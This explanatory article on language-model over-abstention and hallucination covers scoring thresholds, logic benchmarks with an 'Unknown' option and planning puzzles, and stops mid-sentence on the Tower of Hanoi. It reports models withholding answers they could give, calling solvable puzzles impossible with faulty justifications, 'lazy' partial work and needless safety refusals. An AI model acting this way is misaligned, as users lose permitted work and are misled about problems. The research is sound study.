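# When language models say "I don't know" too often: over-abstention and hallucination in logic, mathematics and planning

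## Two ways to fail: a wrong answer and an unnecessary "I don't know"

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to a question or an instruction. Its reply to a question can go wrong in two ways. Hallucination is giving a false or unsupported answer as if it were true. Over-abstention is withholding an answer that the model could have found, with a response such as "I don't know", "unknown" or "this cannot be determined". Making a model abstain on every question would prevent hallucination but cause over-abstention, and making it answer every question would have the opposite effect.

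A model can give either a wrong answer or an unnecessary "I don't know" to this short logic puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, and George is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Suppose three models respond. The first answers "yes", which is correct whether or not Anne is married. If she is unmarried, Jack is the married person looking at her, and if she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. The second answers "no" and gives a fluent explanation, which is a hallucination. The third responds that the matter cannot be determined because Anne's marital status is missing. This is an over-abstention, and a tempting one because her status is indeed missing, but the model wrongly infers from this that the question cannot be answered.

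People make the same mistake. Carroll (2009), in *Are You a Cognitive Miser?*, reported that over 80 percent choose "cannot be determined". The Guardian ran the puzzle and collected more than 200,000 responses, of which 27.68% were "yes", 4.55% "no" and 67.77% "cannot be determined", according to a repost of the column, lifewire.hk's *The Logic Question Almost Everyone Gets Wrong*. Unnecessary abstentions outnumbered wrong answers by about fifteen to one. The column combined the two groups and reported that more than 72% of readers had got it wrong, which is reasonable for a newspaper puzzle but doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

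### Sorting the outcomes

To tell the two failures apart, a tester has to record whether the question has an answer and how the model responded. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, presents these combinations in a table with five filled cells. The table's lower row covers every question that a model ought to decline. The version here limits that row to unanswerable questions, which have no determinable answer, for instance because a needed condition is missing.

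| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | N1: success | N2: hallucination | N3: possible over-abstention |
| **Unanswerable question** | (cannot occur) | N4: hallucination | N5: correct abstention |

Three measures follow from it.

- Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers: (N1 + N2 + N4) / (N1 + N2 + N3 + N4 + N5).
- Selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that it answers correctly: N1 / (N1 + N2 + N4). Wen and colleagues list it as "reliable accuracy".
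- The over-conservativeness score is the share of answerable questions on which it withholds an answer: N3 / (N1 + N2 + N3).

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 80 are answerable and 20 are not. A model answers 50 of the answerable questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 20. It invents answers to 5 of the unanswerable questions and abstains on 15. The model has answered 65 of the 100 questions, so its coverage is 65%. Its selective accuracy is about 77%, because 50 of those 65 answers are correct. Its over-conservativeness score is 25%, because it abstained on 20 of the 80 answerable questions.

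That 25% is an upper limit on over-abstention, not a measurement of it. Some of the 20 questions may simply have been beyond the model, and then withholding an answer was sensible. Separating the two cases takes further evidence, such as asking again with abstention ruled out, or sampling many attempts and counting how often one succeeds. If the model gets 12 of the 20 right when it has to answer, something like 12 of the abstentions were unnecessary. (Only something like 12: on yes-or-no questions a coin would get 10.)

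Coverage and selective accuracy also mean little separately. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, 2,000 trivia questions and released an answer only when an estimate of its correctness exceeded a set threshold. With the threshold at 85%, one of their filters released only two answers. Both were correct, so selective accuracy was 100%, but coverage was 0.1%.

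### When answering pays

How much caution is too much depends on what an error costs. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, where L is zero or more. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p > (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

p > L / (1 + L).

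The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They point out that removing the penalty and giving the model L/(1 + L) of a point for abstaining creates the same incentive.

With L = 0 the threshold is 0, so even a guess with a one in a hundred chance of being right is worth making, and abstaining never raises the score. Most popular benchmarks score this way, which is the main reason Kalai and colleagues argue for changing them. With L = 1 the threshold is one half, and with L = 9 it is nine tenths, because a single error cancels nine correct answers.

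No value of L suits every use. In the same article's example, an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking implies only that L is greater than zero. Whether an abstention is a fault therefore depends on the setting. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when L = 1 and abstain when L = 9.

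The rule also assumes that the model's confidence matches its real chance of success, a property called calibration. A model that is right 95% of the time on some kind of problem, but only 50% confident, will abstain needlessly whenever the threshold lies between 50% and 95%. Overconfidence produces hallucinations instead. On short factual questions, hallucination has been the more visible error. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 such questions to four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and stated the scoring in the prompt. At L = 3 and at L = 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. Over-abstention is therefore not a general trait of language models, and a claim that a model over-abstains needs evidence from the particular kind of task.

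Two invented models, given the same 100 answerable questions, show how much L matters. The bold model answers all of them, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. The cautious model answers 50, 48 correctly and 2 wrongly, and abstains on the other 50.

| Penalty L | Confidence threshold | Bold model (70 − 30L) | Cautious model (48 − 2L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **70** | 48 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | **46** |
| 9 | 0.9 | −200 | **30** |

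The bold model scores higher than the cautious one only when the penalty L is below 22/28, or about 0.79. Suppose that the two models give identical answers wherever both answer, and differ only in when they abstain. On the 50 questions that the cautious model skips, the bold model must then get 22 right and 28 wrong, a success rate of 44%. The confidence threshold at L = 0.79 is also 44%, so the skipped questions are worth attempting as a batch only if the penalty is lower.

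The cautious model could have answered 22 of the 50 skipped questions correctly. If it answered all 50, it would gain those 22 correct answers but add 28 hallucinations. If it could instead pick out 20 on which it would get 19 right and 1 wrong, its score would rise from 48 to 67 at L = 0, from 46 to 64 at L = 1 and from 30 to 40 at L = 9. Whether less over-abstention means more hallucination therefore depends on how well the model, or a check attached to it, can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

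Terven and colleagues kept Qwen3-14B's candidate answers fixed and changed only the filter that decided which ones to release. They replaced a filter based on the original model's confidence with one trained to recognise correct answers. Averaged over two thresholds, the share of trivia questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, for which they did not retrain or recalibrate the filter, the new filter beat the old one on average but still scored slightly worse than never answering, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

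### Four ways of declining

Everyday talk of a model "refusing" or "being lazy" runs together four behaviours that call for different tests.

A plain "I don't know" is about the model's limits and leaves the problem open. It is over-abstention if the model could have found the answer, and correct if the model could not, even if someone else could.

A model that says no solution exists is making a claim about the problem itself, and that claim can be false. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a solvable maze, placed an obstacle at a junction that every route to the exit passes through, and ran an exhaustive search to confirm that no route remained. "No path exists" is the right answer to the blocked maze but a false impossibility claim about the open one. "Cannot be determined" in the marriage puzzle is the same kind of error. If the model could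 have found the path, the false claim is an over-abstention, but it also has the defining feature of a hallucination, because it presents a falsehood as true. It may well do more harm than "I don't know", because it gives people a reason to stop looking for an answer instead of looking elsewhere. Peng and colleagues trained their models to use one label for an unsolvable problem and another for a problem beyond the model's ability.

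The distinction also matters for unanswerable questions. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, deliberately includes some flawed questions. It gives credit for a response that identifies the question as ill-posed, but none for a refusal that doesn't engage with the mathematics, such as "I can't help with this", even though that response falls in the withheld column of the table.

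Stopping before the work is finished is harder to count, because the output may not contain "I don't know". For example, on a task that needs a forty-step plan, a model might write twelve steps and add that the rest follow the same pattern. If it could have written the other twenty-eight, withholding them is effectively over-abstention. If it instead presents the twelve steps as a complete plan, the plan is invalid and the response is a hallucination. A program that checks only whether the plan reaches its goal will mark both responses wrong, so someone has to read them to tell them apart.

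Safety refusal means declining because a request seems harmful. Wen and colleagues distinguish three grounds for abstaining: the nature of the question, the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values, which include safety. A model that refuses a harmless request on safety grounds makes a mistake, but not an over-abstention in the sense used here, because the difficulty of the question plays no part in it. Statistics can make the two mistakes hard to tell apart. Safety researchers use the over-conservativeness score, also called "abstained responses on safe prompts", to count needless safety refusals, so a high score is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of questions produced it.

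### The word "laziness"

Much of this is popularly called "laziness", a name that dates from late 2023, when users complained that GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had begun leaving work for them to do. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) described a startup founder who asked for roughly 50 lines of code and received a few examples to use as a template. On 8 December, OpenAI's ChatGPT account replied that the company had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended the change (posts reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable). On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 2024) described as intended to reduce "cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task".

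Matsakis noted that rewording the request was sometimes enough to get the work done, which suggests that in those cases the model still had the ability and its behaviour had changed. The word is useful because it describes what a model does with a task it could complete, without implying a motive or a dislike of effort.

In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar phrase, "Lazy Reasoning", for a different problem. They studied models that solve tasks by calling external software over several turns, and sorted the steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning by type. They found a great deal of reflection, in which the model goes back over earlier steps, and very little breaking of the task into parts. Such reasoning produces too much text with too little progress, and it can end in a confident wrong answer as easily as in no answer.

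## Logic problems: what happens when "Unknown" is added as an option

Most people who get the marriage puzzle wrong choose "cannot be determined". How would they do if the only options were "yes" and "no"? In *WAKENLLM* (2025), Ling, Tang and colleagues studied language models that answer "Unknown" to solvable problems. In 2026 they rewrote the paper around a more direct experiment and retitled it *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact*. They gave models logic problems whose answer is always True or False, first with only those two options and then with "Unknown" added. Adding "Unknown" sharply increased abstention, an effect they named "abstention inflation".

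### The problems

Half of the problems come from FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), which Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, generated by program. The program builds a proof, turns each formula into a sentence with randomly chosen words, and mixes in irrelevant facts. The sentences are nonsense, so general knowledge is no help. One item asks whether Kendra is presidential, and five of its facts settle the matter:

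1. The eccentric waxes animalism and does not still Manzoni.
2. If that is so, the eccentric is an adventure.
3. Any person who is an adventure entrenches meningoencephalitis.
4. If the eccentric entrenches meningoencephalitis, the greenbottle is a thirstiness.
5. If the greenbottle is a thirstiness, Kendra is presidential.

Each fact leads to the next, so the answer is True. FLD also contains items whose correct label is "unknown". The program makes these by removing some of the facts that a proof needs.

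The other half come from *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), a set of problems in ordinary English. People with training in logic wrote the problems, and an inference program checked the labels. In one problem, the premises list six kinds of wild turkey, state that Tom is a wild turkey, and rule out every kind except Ocellated. So "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True, "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False, and "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown, because no premise mentions Joey. Computer science students who knew formal logic got 96% of the test items right, while high-school and community-college students got 62%.

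Ling and colleagues gave 500 items from each set, half True and half False, to GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which are among their developers' smaller, cheaper models. The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a final answer. The second condition added a third label to the permitted answers ("Unknown" on FLD, "Uncertain" on FOLIO) and changed the instruction to ask whether the hypothesis was true, false or undetermined (on FOLIO, uncertain).

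### What the extra option cost

Averaged over the three models and both sets, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the items. The effect was much larger on FLD, where abstention ranged from 38.6% to 69.4%, than on FOLIO, where it ranged from 15.4% to 22.2%.

GPT-5.4-nano on FLD was the extreme case.

| GPT-5.4-nano on FLD | Correct | Wrong | "Unknown" |
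|---|---|---|---|
| True or False only | 61.9% | 38.1% | – |
| "Unknown" added | 23.2% | 7.4% | 69.4% |

Adding "Unknown" lowered correct answers by 38.7 points and wrong ones by 30.7. If a correct answer adds 1 to the score and an error subtracts L, the model scores 61.9 − 38.1L without the option and 23.2 − 7.4L with it. These are equal when L = 38.7/30.7, or about 1.26, so the option raises the score only when L is larger than that. At L = 1 the model does better without the option (23.8 against 15.8), and at L = 3 it does far better with it (1.0 against −52.4). Over all three models and both sets, the scores are equal when L is about 1.35.

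The loss of nearly 39 points of accuracy is less serious than it seems, because the answers GPT-5.4-nano did give became more reliable. Before "Unknown" was added as an option, the model answered 38% of the problems incorrectly, and users could not tell which. Afterwards it answered fewer than a third of the problems, but 76% of those answers were correct, up from 62%.

In the final version of the paper, Ling and colleagues added a notice that they had accessed the commercial models through a partner company, which ran them on its own computers. Performance there was very different from that of the public versions, and they were still investigating why. The absolute figures therefore apply to those deployments, and someone who repeats the test on the public GPT-5.4-nano may well get different results.

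### The word or the choice

Ling and colleagues then varied how the option was presented to see what affected abstention. Labelling the three answers A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points. Moving "Unknown" to first or second place in the list changed it by no more than 4.1 points. Replacing "Unknown" with synonyms such as "Indeterminate" made no significant difference either.

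One variation replaced "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", so models had to choose between True, False and that word. They chose it about as often as they had chosen "Unknown", with the rate changing by 2.5 points on average and by 6.2 at most.

Ling and colleagues conclude from this that the trigger is "structural, not semantic", meaning that an extra option is enough, whatever it is called. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the instruction still included the three verdicts "true, false, or undetermined". A reader who saw the labels True, False and Triangular would also work out that Triangular stood for "undetermined". To show that meaning is irrelevant, the experiment would have had to remove "undetermined" from the instruction as well.

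Results on ordinary exam questions also suggest that meaning matters. On four sets of four-option questions, covering science, medicine, general academic subjects and verbal reasoning, adding a fifth option labelled "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, and no model chose it for more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. Difficulty alone can't explain abstention, because on LogiQA, the verbal reasoning set, the three models got between 27% and 49% of the questions wrong without the option and still rarely chose it when it was available. The failure on LogiQA was hallucination, and the models should have abstained more often.

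The difference may arise partly because "undetermined" can be the correct answer to a logic problem. In the full FLD and FOLIO sets, the facts often neither prove nor disprove a statement. An exam question nearly always has a correct answer among its options, and these prompts told the models to select an option without saying when "Unknown" would be right.

### Could the models have answered?

Ling and colleagues took the solvable items on which a model had abstained, removed the "Unknown" option and asked again. The models got 66.1% right. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could already answer most of these questions when they abstained.

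On a two-way choice, though, a coin gets 50%. Suppose that a model knows the answer on a share α of the items and guesses on the rest. Its success rate P is then

P = α + (1 − α)/2, and so α = 2P − 1.

With P = 66.1%, α is about 32%. Ling and colleagues make this calculation in an appendix and conclude that the models could have solved roughly one in three of the problems they abstained on. The figure varies widely between models and problem sets, from 67% down to 5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD. In that last case, the model got 52.5% right on the rerun, which is statistically no better than chance. Its accuracy had fallen the most in the study, but it mostly couldn't solve the problems it declined.

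Even 32% may be too high an estimate of how often the models could have answered correctly when they abstained. The rerun gave them a second attempt without the "Unknown" option, but the prompt also told them to pay more attention and avoid mistakes. It added that the question could be reasoned out, which strongly hinted that an answer existed. Wording of this kind can have large effects. In the 2025 version of the study, the researchers told models that an earlier answer was wrong and suggested a label. On solvable FLD items, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 64 points depending on whether the suggestions were all correct or all wrong, while GPT-4o's differed by 8.

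The models' first answers, given before any urging, allow a rough check. Adding the "Unknown" option led the models to abstain on 34.5% of items and lowered accuracy by 19.8 points. If their answers to the other items stayed about the same, they had originally got 57% (19.8/34.5) of the abandoned items right. By the formula, this implies that they knew the answers to only about 15% of those items and that the rest of the lost accuracy came from lucky guesses.

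The two-option version of the task is also easier for a reason unrelated to confidence: either the statement or its negation is guaranteed to be provable. A model that proves 40% of the true statements, refutes none of the false ones, and answers False whenever it finds no proof would score 70% on a balanced set. If it were given an "Unknown" option and reported only what it had proved, its accuracy would drop to 20%, with 80% abstention, even though its reasoning had not changed.

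The abstentions are still a real loss if the models could have answered a third, or even a sixth, of those items correctly. But the "Unknown" option is useful for items that have no answer. When Ling and colleagues tested FLD and FOLIO items whose correct label was "Unknown", the models chose it 85.1% of the time, against 34.5% on the solvable items. In an even mixture of the two kinds, about 71% of the "Unknown" answers would be correct.

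### What the models wrote

The researchers also asked the models whether they had abstained because the problem was too difficult or because the information given was insufficient for any answer. Every model chose insufficient information at least 94.6% of the time on every problem set.

This is less surprising than it looks, because the FLD prompt had introduced "Unknown" as the label for "undetermined", so a model that gave the other explanation would have contradicted its own answer. It still shows that the models were making false claims about the problems rather than admitting their own limits.

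The written reasoning shows how some of these false claims came about. When GPT-5.4-nano could answer only True or False, it followed the chain about Kendra through all five steps and answered True. With "Unknown" available, it found the rule linking Kendra to the greenbottle, noted that no fact in the list called the greenbottle a thirstiness, and stopped. That observation was correct, but the model needed to derive the step from the other facts, as it had done before.

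Ling and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the reasoning still reaches the answer but the model overrides it at the end. To test this, they extracted a verdict from each piece of reasoning using a small language model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. Across all solvable items, this small model failed to find the correct verdict in 34.4% of the reasoning texts written without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% of those written with it. This 2.6-point rise is much smaller than the 19.8-point fall in accuracy.

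There is no such support on the items where the models abstained. The reader found the correct verdict in 40.6% of those texts, the opposite verdict in 37.4%, and neither in the rest. Of the texts in which the reader found a verdict, 52% had the correct one, which is indistinguishable from chance, as the paper acknowledges.

One of the paper's worked examples is also doubtful. Its premises include that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, that every employee is a wage earner, that every wage earner is human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone. The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, and FOLIO labels it False. Jack must be human, so the label is right if "either a human or a phone" excludes being both. Otherwise, Jack might be both, and GPT-5.4-nano's answer of "Uncertain" is correct. The paper counts that answer as an abstention error and cites the model's remark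 that Jack might not be a phone as support for False. But the remark shows only that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premises, which is consistent with "Uncertain".

### The layer probe

A language model computes its next word in a series of layers. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the intermediate result after each layer, which roughly shows the word the model would produce if it stopped there. Ling and colleagues used it on three versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, and compared prompts with and without the "Unknown" option. They measured how much the option raised the score for the word "Unknown" on a logarithmic scale.

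The rise came almost entirely in the last 8 of 33 layers, and its size depended on how the model was trained. At the final layer, the rise was 11.7 in the instruction-tuned version, which was further trained on example requests and good responses. It was 5.4 in the base model, which had only learned to continue text, and 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning without instruction tuning.

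This is the best evidence in the study that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to say "Unknown". It is weaker evidence that "Unknown" overrides a correct answer inside the model. Listing a word as a permitted answer should raise that word's score anyway, and the researchers did not look for True or False in the middle layers, so they can only infer that a correct answer was present. The probe also required a one-word reply with no written reasoning, unlike the main experiment. The score for "Unknown" was nearly the same on items where the model abstained as on items it got wrong even without the option, so it barely distinguishes the two. A later section covers other internal measurements that distinguish them better.

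### Difficulty, tuning and size

Abstention rose with the number of steps in the shortest proof, with a rank correlation of 0.32, though it could exceed 20% even on problems of one to three steps. When asked three more times, the models repeated "Unknown" every time on 66.1% of the items (the match with the earlier 66.1% is a coincidence). If each attempt were an independent draw at that model's usual abstention rate on that problem set, the figure would be 8.2%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, increased abstention by at most 7.4 points. The effect therefore isn't noise, but it could still be ordinary difficulty, since a model that can't solve a problem will tend to fail on it every time.

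Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models, at four sizes to separate the effects of tuning and size. In the two smallest, tuning raised both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, abstention on solvable items rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, tuning still improved accuracy but added almost no abstention. The difference in abstention shrank because larger tuned models abstained less than smaller ones, while larger base models abstained more.

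The researchers suggest that instruction tuning rewards "I don't know" equally for unanswerable questions and hard ones, so the model learns that abstaining on anything difficult is acceptable. That would explain the pattern, but they didn't check it against any training data.

### Other tests with three answers

Other groups have found the same tendency, which matters given the doubts about how the commercial models were deployed. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, asked five models for a list of proof steps and a verdict of True, False or Uncertain. Besides FOLIO, they used ProofWriter, a synthetic set with short rules, and ProverQA, whose harder problems take six to nine steps. These were the verdicts on items whose correct answer was True or False:

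| Problem set | Correct | "Uncertain" | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 77.1% | 19.7% | 3.1% |
| ProofWriter | 81.2% | 18.7% | 0.1% |
| ProverQA | 51.1% | 47.4% | 1.4% |

The FOLIO figure falls inside the range that Ling and colleagues found. When these models failed on a solvable problem, they nearly always did so by abstaining. The average hides large differences between the models. Out of 30 ProofWriter problems at each depth, GPT-5 Nano abstained on at most 4, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abstained on as many as 20.

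Canoğlu and Qara also checked each step with Prover9, a program that searches for formal proofs. The steps were mostly sound, but there were too few of them. On ProverQA, 71% of the proofs that ended in a wrong "Uncertain" had no step that the prover rejected, about the same as for correct answers, but they averaged 4.9 steps, compared with 8.7 for correct answers. In one ProofWriter problem, the question is whether Bob is green. The rules lead from Bob being cold to his being smart, then furry, big, kind and finally not green. Grok 4.3 derived that Bob is smart, said that nothing connected him to being green or not green, and stopped. The Kendra item went wrong in much the same way, so unfinished search seems a better explanation than a last-minute override, at least for these problems. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025), which introduced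 ProverQA, describes a similar case in which a model was "uncertain" whether the footballer Robert Lewandowski plays for Bayern Munich. After further training on ProverQA problems, the model completed the chain and answered False.

If a model abstains because its search is unfinished, another program can finish the search. Whenever a model answered "Uncertain", Canoğlu and Qara had Prover9 try to prove the statement, and then its negation, from the premises and the steps it had verified. The prover replaced 378 abstentions with answers, of which 326 were right and 52 wrong. In 19 of the 52, "Uncertain" had been the correct label. Using the prover this way is worthwhile unless one new hallucination does more harm than about 6.3 correct answers do good. Most of the errors came from faulty translation into formal logic. If the translated premises contradict each other, the prover can prove any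 statement from them.

Asking the model again more carefully gives a smaller and less reliable gain. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger models on 204 FOLIO items, written as logical formulas, and asked for a label with no written reasoning. GPT-5.2 answered "Unknown" on 41.5% of the solvable items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 72.6%, even though the prompt told them not to use that label for doubts about their own reasoning. These rates are weak evidence of what the models can do when they are allowed to work through a problem.

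The researchers then asked about each statement and its negation. If one is true the other must be false, so a definite answer to either settles both. When the model answered "Unknown" to both, they asked again. If necessary, they then asked a yes-or-no question about each, and accepted the result only when exactly one answer was "yes". Converting their percentages to counts gives 69 right and 18 wrong answers for GPT-5.2 before this change, and 78 right and 16 wrong after it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 30 right and 20 wrong to 52 right and 32 wrong, which is an improvement only if each wrong answer cancels out fewer than about 1.8 right ones. The number of undetermined items to which Claude gave a definite answer rose from 13 to 21.

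Models also make the opposite mistake of calling a conclusion False merely because the premises don't prove it. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) contains a prompt for FOLIO, tuned to the errors of GPT-4.1-mini, that warns against this. The prompt also warns against answering "Uncertain" when the premises contradict the conclusion, so discouraging either error risks making the other more common.

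Models can also give up when there is no "Unknown" to choose. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight models with yes-or-no questions about whether a statement could be proved from a small logic program. Half of the statements could. As the proofs grew past ten levels deep, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 drifted towards answering "no" to everything. GPT-5.5 held out longest, but its accuracy fell to 67% at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog interpreter, which runs such programs, solves even the largest of these problems in half a second.

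The deeper problems were also much longer, so in a second test, on four open models, the researchers varied the depth and kept the program length fixed. Accuracy still fell, from 85.5% on statements that needed no derivation to 68.3% at depth 10. Length alone lowered accuracy by a comparable amount, since the same models scored 99% on the easiest kind of statement when the program was short.

A wrong "no" counts as a hallucination here because "no" is a definite answer, although the behaviour looks much like stopping early and choosing "Unknown". At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that 97 of 100 provable statements lacked support, claiming that conditions were missing when they were present. It was right about 91 of the 100 unprovable statements, but its reasoning mentioned the missing fact in only 11% of those cases.

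## Planning puzzles: solvable tasks called impossible and solutions left unfinished

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. A program can check every action in a proposed plan, and on a small puzzle it can also work out whether any plan exists. A tester can therefore distinguish between illegal plans, false claims that no plan exists, and plans with correct steps that stop before the goal.

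### Blocksworld and its disguised versions

In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks between stacks. It can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. If a blue block sits on an orange one and the goal is the reverse, the plan has four steps: lift the blue block, put it on the table, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one. PlanBench, a set of planning tests from Arizona State University, includes 600 of these puzzles, with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps.

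Mystery Blocksworld has the same puzzles in different words. Picking a block up from the table becomes "Attack", putting one down becomes "Succumb", and an empty hand becomes "Harmony". A third version replaces the terms with random strings such as "j4gv801gnu2it0yj". The meaning of the words doesn't affect Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, which solves all 600 puzzles in every version, typically in a fraction of a second.

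In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave the puzzles to o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had released that September. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. The model solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles, 52.8% of the Mystery ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. None of the older models the researchers tested solved more than 62.6% of the plain puzzles or 5% of the Mystery ones.

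### What o1-preview called impossible

When OpenAI launched o1, it claimed that the model could recognise unsolvable problems. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues took 100 of the small puzzles and added a condition to each goal that made it unreachable. In an example from the first version of their paper, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the goal requires block C to be on block D and D to be on C.

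| o1-preview's response | Plain words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable puzzle: "no plan exists" | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable puzzle: a dot or "[empty plan]" | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable puzzle: a full plan, necessarily wrong | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable puzzle: "no plan exists" | 0% | 11.5% |

Earlier models had generally scored 0% on the first and last rows because they almost never called any puzzle impossible. When o1-preview called a plain puzzle impossible, it was right every time. On the puzzles with random strings, only 16 of its 85 such claims (19%) were correct, because it also called 69 (11.5%) of the 600 solvable puzzles impossible.

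That percentage depends on the mix of puzzles, since the test had six solvable ones for every unsolvable one. With equal numbers of each, about 58% of the claims would have been true, which is not much better than guessing. Someone who picked 85 of the 700 puzzles at random would have hit about 12 unsolvable ones, and chance could easily account for the difference between that and the 16 o1-preview got right. On these puzzles, a claim from o1-preview that no plan existed was almost no evidence that the puzzle was unsolvable.

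It is hard to say how many of the 69 false claims were also over-abstentions, because the researchers did not ask again with "impossible" ruled out as an answer. If o1-preview could have solved these 69 puzzles at the same rate as the ones it attempted (about 42%), about 29 of the claims were over-abstentions. The true number is probably lower, since the model is more likely to have called the harder puzzles impossible. The estimate is also rough because the prompt included a worked example in the impossibility test but not in the test that produced the 37.3%.

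The prompt's wording may have lowered the recognition rates on unsolvable puzzles. The published example told the model to find a plan and write nothing else, so a blank response may have been the closest it could come to saying that no plan existed while following the instructions. Valmeekam and colleagues marked blanks wrong, reasoning that an empty plan is correct only if the goal already holds. Counting blanks as recognition would raise the rates to 46% and 21%, but most responses would still be plans for impossible goals.

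For some of those plans, o1-preview also generated a faulty justification. One was that a condition counted as met because it had been true at some point during the plan. Another was that block A was on block C because A was on B and B was on C.

Where a conventional planner can read the puzzle, it can catch the false claims. Fast Downward finds a plan for each of the 600 solvable puzzles, so running it after every "no plan exists" would have exposed all 69. (It would also have made the language model unnecessary.)

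### A puzzle that a safety filter blocked

The same study has no Mystery Blocksworld results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro because the model returned no plans. Valmeekam and colleagues reproduce the response they got instead, which lists "SAFETY" as the reason for stopping and rates the probability of dangerous content as medium, and of hate speech, harassment and sexual content as negligible. They describe this as the model claiming that an answer would be harmful, but it looks more like the output of an automatic filter than a refusal in the model's own words.

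The vocabulary probably caused Gemini's refusals. A Mystery puzzle asks the solver to "Attack" one object and "Feast" on another, and mentions "Pain". Gemini answered the plain puzzles, though it solved at most 24% of them, so this was a safety refusal rather than an over-abstention. Valmeekam and colleagues sensibly left the result blank. Counting the missing plans as abstentions would have made Gemini appear to give up on every Mystery puzzle.

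### Later tests with unsolvable puzzles

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, ran a larger test on older models. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English, 10 of them unsolvable, and gave them to two versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 2.0, none of them reasoning models. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. The prompts included instructions for declaring a task unsolvable. The models had to give a complete plan in some runs and could act one step at a time in others.

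The models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%, and called a solvable task impossible in 1 of 1,440. Their claims of impossibility were therefore almost always correct but rare, and on most unsolvable tasks they produced or carried out a plan that could not work. The 32 successes also overstate the models' ability, because 13 of the 22 that came from complete plans concerned a single task in which a robot's grippers are neither free nor holding anything, so it can never pick up a ball.

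This result is very different from the one on logic problems, where adding "Unknown" led models to abstain on about a third of solvable items. An extra answer option is evidently not enough to cause abstention. The models may have avoided "No plan exists" because it is a stronger claim than "undetermined", although the logic results also came from different models.

The tasks also kept meaningful action names, as does plain Blocksworld, where o1-preview made no false impossibility claims either. All 69 of its false claims came from puzzles whose terms were gibberish. That could mean a model calls a puzzle impossible when it can't follow the description, but neither study tested this directly.

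### The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

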